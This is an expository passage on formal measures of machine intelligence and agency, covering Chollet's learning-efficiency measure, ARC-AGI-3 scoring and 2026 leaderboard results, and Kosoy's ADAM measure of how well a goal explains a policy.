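According to *The Wrong Razor*, weakness stays the same however the hypotheses are recoded, whereas defending one machine as "natural" still leaves the ranking of policies dependent on that machine. The paper proves that choosing the weakest correct rule is optimal if the requirements an agent has not yet met are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change their probabilities. It also expresses an agent's limits as regret. For a fixed representation of the world, the lowest attainable average regret equals a penalty for the information the representation loses.

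The exchangeability assumption does part of what the simplicity prior did. If a robot will almost certainly have to stay near its charger and will almost never have to do anything else, keeping its options open has little value, and a stronger rule may serve it better. Using weakness removes the dependence on a programming language, but someone still has to judge which demands are likely to arise.

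## Measures based on learning efficiency and on agency

Regret and the Legg–Hutter score depend only on the reward an agent earns, so an agent with the right answers built in does at least as well as one that has to work them out. Both measures also need someone to specify the reward. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that discounts built-in knowledge. Kosoy proposed one that needs no given reward and instead uses the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour.

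### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The definition distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces, and attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an *intelligent system*, and a network it has trained to play one game is a *skill program*. In a training phase, the system practises and revises its skill program. In an evaluation phase, the final skill program faces new situations without further input from the system.

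For a given task, let $s$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill. Let $K(s\mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it can use $x$ as input. The measure uses three quantities, each as a share of $K(s)$:

- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system contains before training. If $A_0$ is the initial system, then $P=\big(K(s)-K(s\mid A_0)\big)/K(s)$.
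- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives in training and does not yet have. If $A_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it then receives, $E=\sum_t\big(K(s\mid A_t)-K(s\mid A_t,d_t)\big)/K(s)$.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the part of the solution that is still missing if one has the initial system and the shortest program $q$ that would have done perfectly in training. In symbols, $G=K(s\mid q,A_0)/K(s)$.

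The intelligence of the system over a range of tasks is then

$$I=\operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks } i}\Big[\omega_i\,\theta_i\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{i,C}}{P_i+E_{i,C}}\Big].$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the required skill at task $i$ and $\omega_i$ is the value the examiner places on reaching it. A *curriculum* $C$ is one possible course of training, with probability $p_C$. The sum covers only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time gets half the credit.

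Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that worked in training would fail later. Chollet gives the example of labelling points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The very short rule "true above zero" fits both, but it mislabels a later point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one is longer, but it gets all three right. Preparing for an uncertain future requires information that the shortest summary of the past leaves out.

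### Systems with the same final skill

Suppose the solution to a task takes 100 bits. Two systems each start with 20 of these bits and have to learn ten facts of 8 bits each. A teacher presents one fact per step and repeats it until the system has learned it. The fast learner needs to see each fact once, and the slow learner ten times. A third system starts with five of the facts built in, and a fourth starts with the whole solution.

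All four systems end up equally skilled. The table assumes that $\omega$ and $\theta$ are 1, and that the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for the first two systems and 0.25 for the third. The last column gives the regret if a system receives no reward until it has the solution and a reward of 1 per step from then on.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Chollet's measure | Regret |
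|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 100 |
| Five facts built in | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience is ten times as large because each repetition offers it 8 bits it hasn't yet learned. Repeating a fact the fast learner already knows would add nothing to its experience.

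Regret and Chollet's measure both rank the fast learner above the slow one, but they treat built-in knowledge differently. The system with the whole solution built in has the lowest regret but also the lowest score on Chollet's measure. Priors and experience add up to 1 in both the first and third rows, so the third system scores lower than the first only because the task requires less generalization from it.

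### Information instead of reward

Chollet's measure counts only the information the system needed and, unlike cumulative regret, ignores rewards during training. At the terminal with a 20-digit password, an agent that guesses at random and remembers nothing needs twice as many attempts on average as one that remembers its failures, so its regret is about twice as high. But a failed attempt provides almost no information, so the forgetful agent's experience comes to about 21.4 bits, 7% more than the other agent's 20.

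Traps also matter less in Chollet's measure, because the evaluation starts from a fresh copy of the task. In the two-button problem, a system could press the wrong button in training, observe that it leads to Hell, and produce a skill program that presses the other one. The measure would not penalise the training run that ended in Hell. Chollet notes that one could add terms for risk, time, energy or computation, but leaves this to others.

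The measure needs no universal prior over environments, but someone must choose the tasks, their values and the required levels of skill. Chollet accepts this and argues that even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding short routes through a small set of points on a map, for example, but do worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route. Chollet therefore rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted and proposes to measure AI on tasks that matter to people.

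A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. In practice, nobody can compute the formula's three quantities exactly because they all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so a real test has to replace them with something easier to observe.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

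Chollet introduced a set of visual puzzles along with the definition, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now develops the series. The current version, which the Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win.

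The benchmark measures efficiency by counting actions. If a person completes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the official scoring program gives the agent

$$\min\big(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\big)$$

for that level, as *VISTA* (2026) sets out. An unfinished level scores zero. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the person keeps only a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last contributes a third of the total and the first only a fifteenth. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

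The baseline is a typical first-time player. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the Foundation ranks the players who finished it by how many actions they took and uses the middle player as the baseline. If there are two middle players, it uses the one who took more actions.

This comparator also has to explore, whereas the usual comparator for regret knows the environment from the start. An agent therefore loses no credit for exploration that a person would also need. Testing the games on people also keeps password terminals out of the benchmark, because the Foundation considers a game only if at least two of the ten players complete all of it.

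If each action gives a reward of −1, the difference $a-h$ is the agent's regret relative to the person. The score uses a ratio instead, so the same regret lowers it less on long levels. An agent that takes 90 more actions than the person scores 1% on a level that takes the person 10 actions and 28% on one that takes the person 100.

The score does not account for computation or prior knowledge. An agent may compute for any length of time between moves, although the Foundation reports the cost of each run separately. To make the comparison between people and machines fair, the games avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions, and rely only on basic ideas that people are thought to have from birth, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. But an agent that had practised on millions of similar games would still get full credit for its efficiency, whereas Chollet's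 formula would reduce that credit to account for the practice.

The Foundation believes such practice affected results on the two earlier versions. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in the grid, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. The Foundation therefore keeps most of the new games private and makes them different from the public ones. It also excludes systems built specifically for the benchmark from its main leaderboard.

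### Results on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results for newer models.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
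| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score therefore measures a model together with its memory. This is natural for a theory of agents, since an agent that forgets part of the history follows a different policy.

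An agent can also learn a game without changing its neural network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then records the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

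When scores are near 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best agents. An agent gets the maximum score for a game once it completes every level as efficiently as the human comparator. The Foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether systems can create new ideas.

These results are evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that success at such games carries over to other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The Foundation found evidence of this problem in software that researchers had tuned on a few public games. The software raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

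### Goals that the agent cannot observe

ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal from the player, but its designers still decide what counts as winning. In the Legg–Hutter score, the reward is part of what the agent observes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that this is very restrictive, because many agents care about things they never observe. For example, a person may want fewer people to suffer from malaria, even in places that person will never visit.

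If the hidden goal is replaced with an observable one by averaging over everything the agent cannot see, a regret bound for the averaged goal may guarantee nothing about the real one. Suppose that at each step an agent sends medicine to one of two villages. In one environment, only the first village has malaria, and in the other, only the second does. The agent considers both environments equally likely and never observes the results of its choices. Each choice has an average value of 0.5, so an agent that always chooses the first village has zero regret on the averaged goal. But if the malaria is in the second village, the agent's regret on the real goal is 1 per step forever.

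This example has no trap, since the agent can change villages at any time. But by the same argument as for the two buttons, every agent has regret of at least $T/2$ in one of the two environments. So excluding traps is not enough to make a class learnable when rewards are hidden. For environments without states, *partial monitoring*, a branch of learning theory, classifies which regret bounds are possible. Kosoy wants to extend it to environments with states.

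### A measure of agency

Kosoy's *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure*, or ADAM, measures how well some goal explains a given policy. Kosoy wants to use such a theory to infer what people value from their behaviour, and to study how agents can arise unintentionally, for instance through evolution or as a by-product of training an AI.

A goal here is any computable function $U$ that gives each complete history of actions and observations a value between 0 and 1. A universal machine $M$ supplies a universal prior $\zeta_M$ over environments. The agency of a policy $\pi$ is

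$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb E_{\zeta_M}^{\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb E_{\zeta_M}^{\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big).$$

The inner minimum is the length, in bits, of the simplest policy that pursues the goal at least as well as $\pi$ does under that prior. It is large if simple policies cannot match $\pi$. The formula then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior, and takes the highest result over all goals and priors.

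Suppose a robot's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. Three possible explanations of its behaviour might compare as follows:

| Goal | Bits for goal and prior | Bits for the simplest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plants in a greenhouse alive | 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Do exactly what this policy does | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Accept any outcome | 20 | 10 | −10 |

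The first explanation is the best of the three. If no other explanation does better, the robot's agency is 6,000 bits. Kosoy informally interprets this to mean that 6,000 of the 10,000 bits in the robot's description contribute to its pursuit of a goal.

The second row is the reply to an old objection. Every policy is optimal for a goal that rewards following that policy, so even a rock could be described as an agent whose goal is to lie still. Armstrong and Mindermann argued on similar grounds that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal. But describing such a goal requires describing the policy, which takes about $K(\pi)$ bits. The simplest policy that does as well takes at most $K(\pi)$ bits, since $\pi$ itself does as well. Subtracting the first length from the second therefore gives at most zero, up to a constant, so the contrived goal earns the policy no credit for agency.

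Changing the machine used to measure complexity changes $g$ by at most a constant. This is an advantage over the Legg–Hutter score, which lies between 0 and 1, so a change of machine could reverse a ranking. Agency has no upper limit, and AIXI's is infinite because no computable policy does quite as well as AIXI at AIXI's own goal. Two policies whose agency differs by only a few bits may still swap ranks when the machine changes.

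*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also considers a variant that replaces the simplest matching policy with the probability that a random program does as well. If one random program in $2^{100}$ matches $\pi$, this probability contributes 100 bits. The variant can never contribute much more than the original measure, because the simplest matching policy is one of the programs that could be drawn at random. Whether the two measures always agree up to a constant is an open question.

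### Short programs that pursue goals well

A policy's agency can exceed the length of its description by at most a constant. This is an objection to the measure, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be very short. If such a program takes 2,000 bits, its agency is at most about 2,000 bits, however well it pursues its goal.

Short programs can also lower the agency of other policies. Suppose a large neural network solves Rubik's cubes in few moves, and its description takes a million bits. A short program that tries every sequence of moves in order of length always finds the shortest solution. Explaining the network by the goal "solve the cube in few moves" therefore contributes no more to its agency than the length of this short program, even though the program could take too long to run in practice.

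This happens because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Kosoy acknowledges that ADAM inherits AIXI's other problems, and expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior with versions suited to limited computation. If the measure also counted running time, exhaustive search would no longer be a simple way to match the network. Until then, a low score may mean that a policy pursues no goal, or that a short program is enough to pursue its goal well.

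Randomness alone does not seem to produce much agency either. A random string of a million bits is almost certainly complex, but a policy built from it will probably not pursue any goal. Kosoy conjectures that if a program turns coin tosses into policies, their average agency is at most about the length of the program.

### Inferring a policy's goal

The goal that attains, or nearly attains, the maximum in the formula is a natural candidate for the policy's goal. Kosoy studies this by fixing the prior and looking only for the goal. In the simplest case, the policy is perfectly optimal, meaning that it is AIXI for some computable goal.

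Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable goals, then the goals are essentially the same, meaning that near every possible history one is a rescaled version of the other, $U_1=\alpha U_2+\beta$ with $\alpha>0$. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that the conjecture is false in this form.

As a counterexample, suppose the first goal gives 1/2 for pressing a left-hand key at step 1, 1/4 for pressing it at step 2, 1/8 at step 3 and so on, while the second gives 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on for the same actions. Pressing the key at every step is optimal for both goals in every environment. However, each press is worth twice as much as the next under the first goal and three times as much under the second, so no rescaling can turn one goal into the other, no matter how long a history has passed.

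The example shows that optimal behaviour can leave part of a goal undetermined, in this case how much the agent cares about the future. But the policy in the example is trivial, so its agency is close to zero. The example therefore does not rule out a version of the conjecture restricted to highly agentic policies, and Kosoy thinks other versions may be true.

### What each measure takes as given

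The table also includes the failure rate over many goals. None of these measures limits how much an agent may compute.

| Measure | Reward or goal | Environments and prior | Comparator | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | Given reward | A chosen class, no prior | Usually the best policy for someone who knows the environment | In small, known classes; otherwise proofs can limit it |
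| Legg–Hutter score | Given reward | All computable environments, universal prior | None | No, but sampling gives estimates |
| Failure rate | Given set of goals | One environment, no prior | Best policy for each goal | In small, known environments |
| Chollet's measure | Given tasks, values and skill levels | A chosen range of tasks | None | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | Winning, which the agent must work out how to do | A fixed set of games | Typical first-time human player | Yes, by counting actions |
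| ADAM | None given; the goal that best explains the policy | All computable environments; the prior that best explains the policy | Simplest policy that does at least as well | No |
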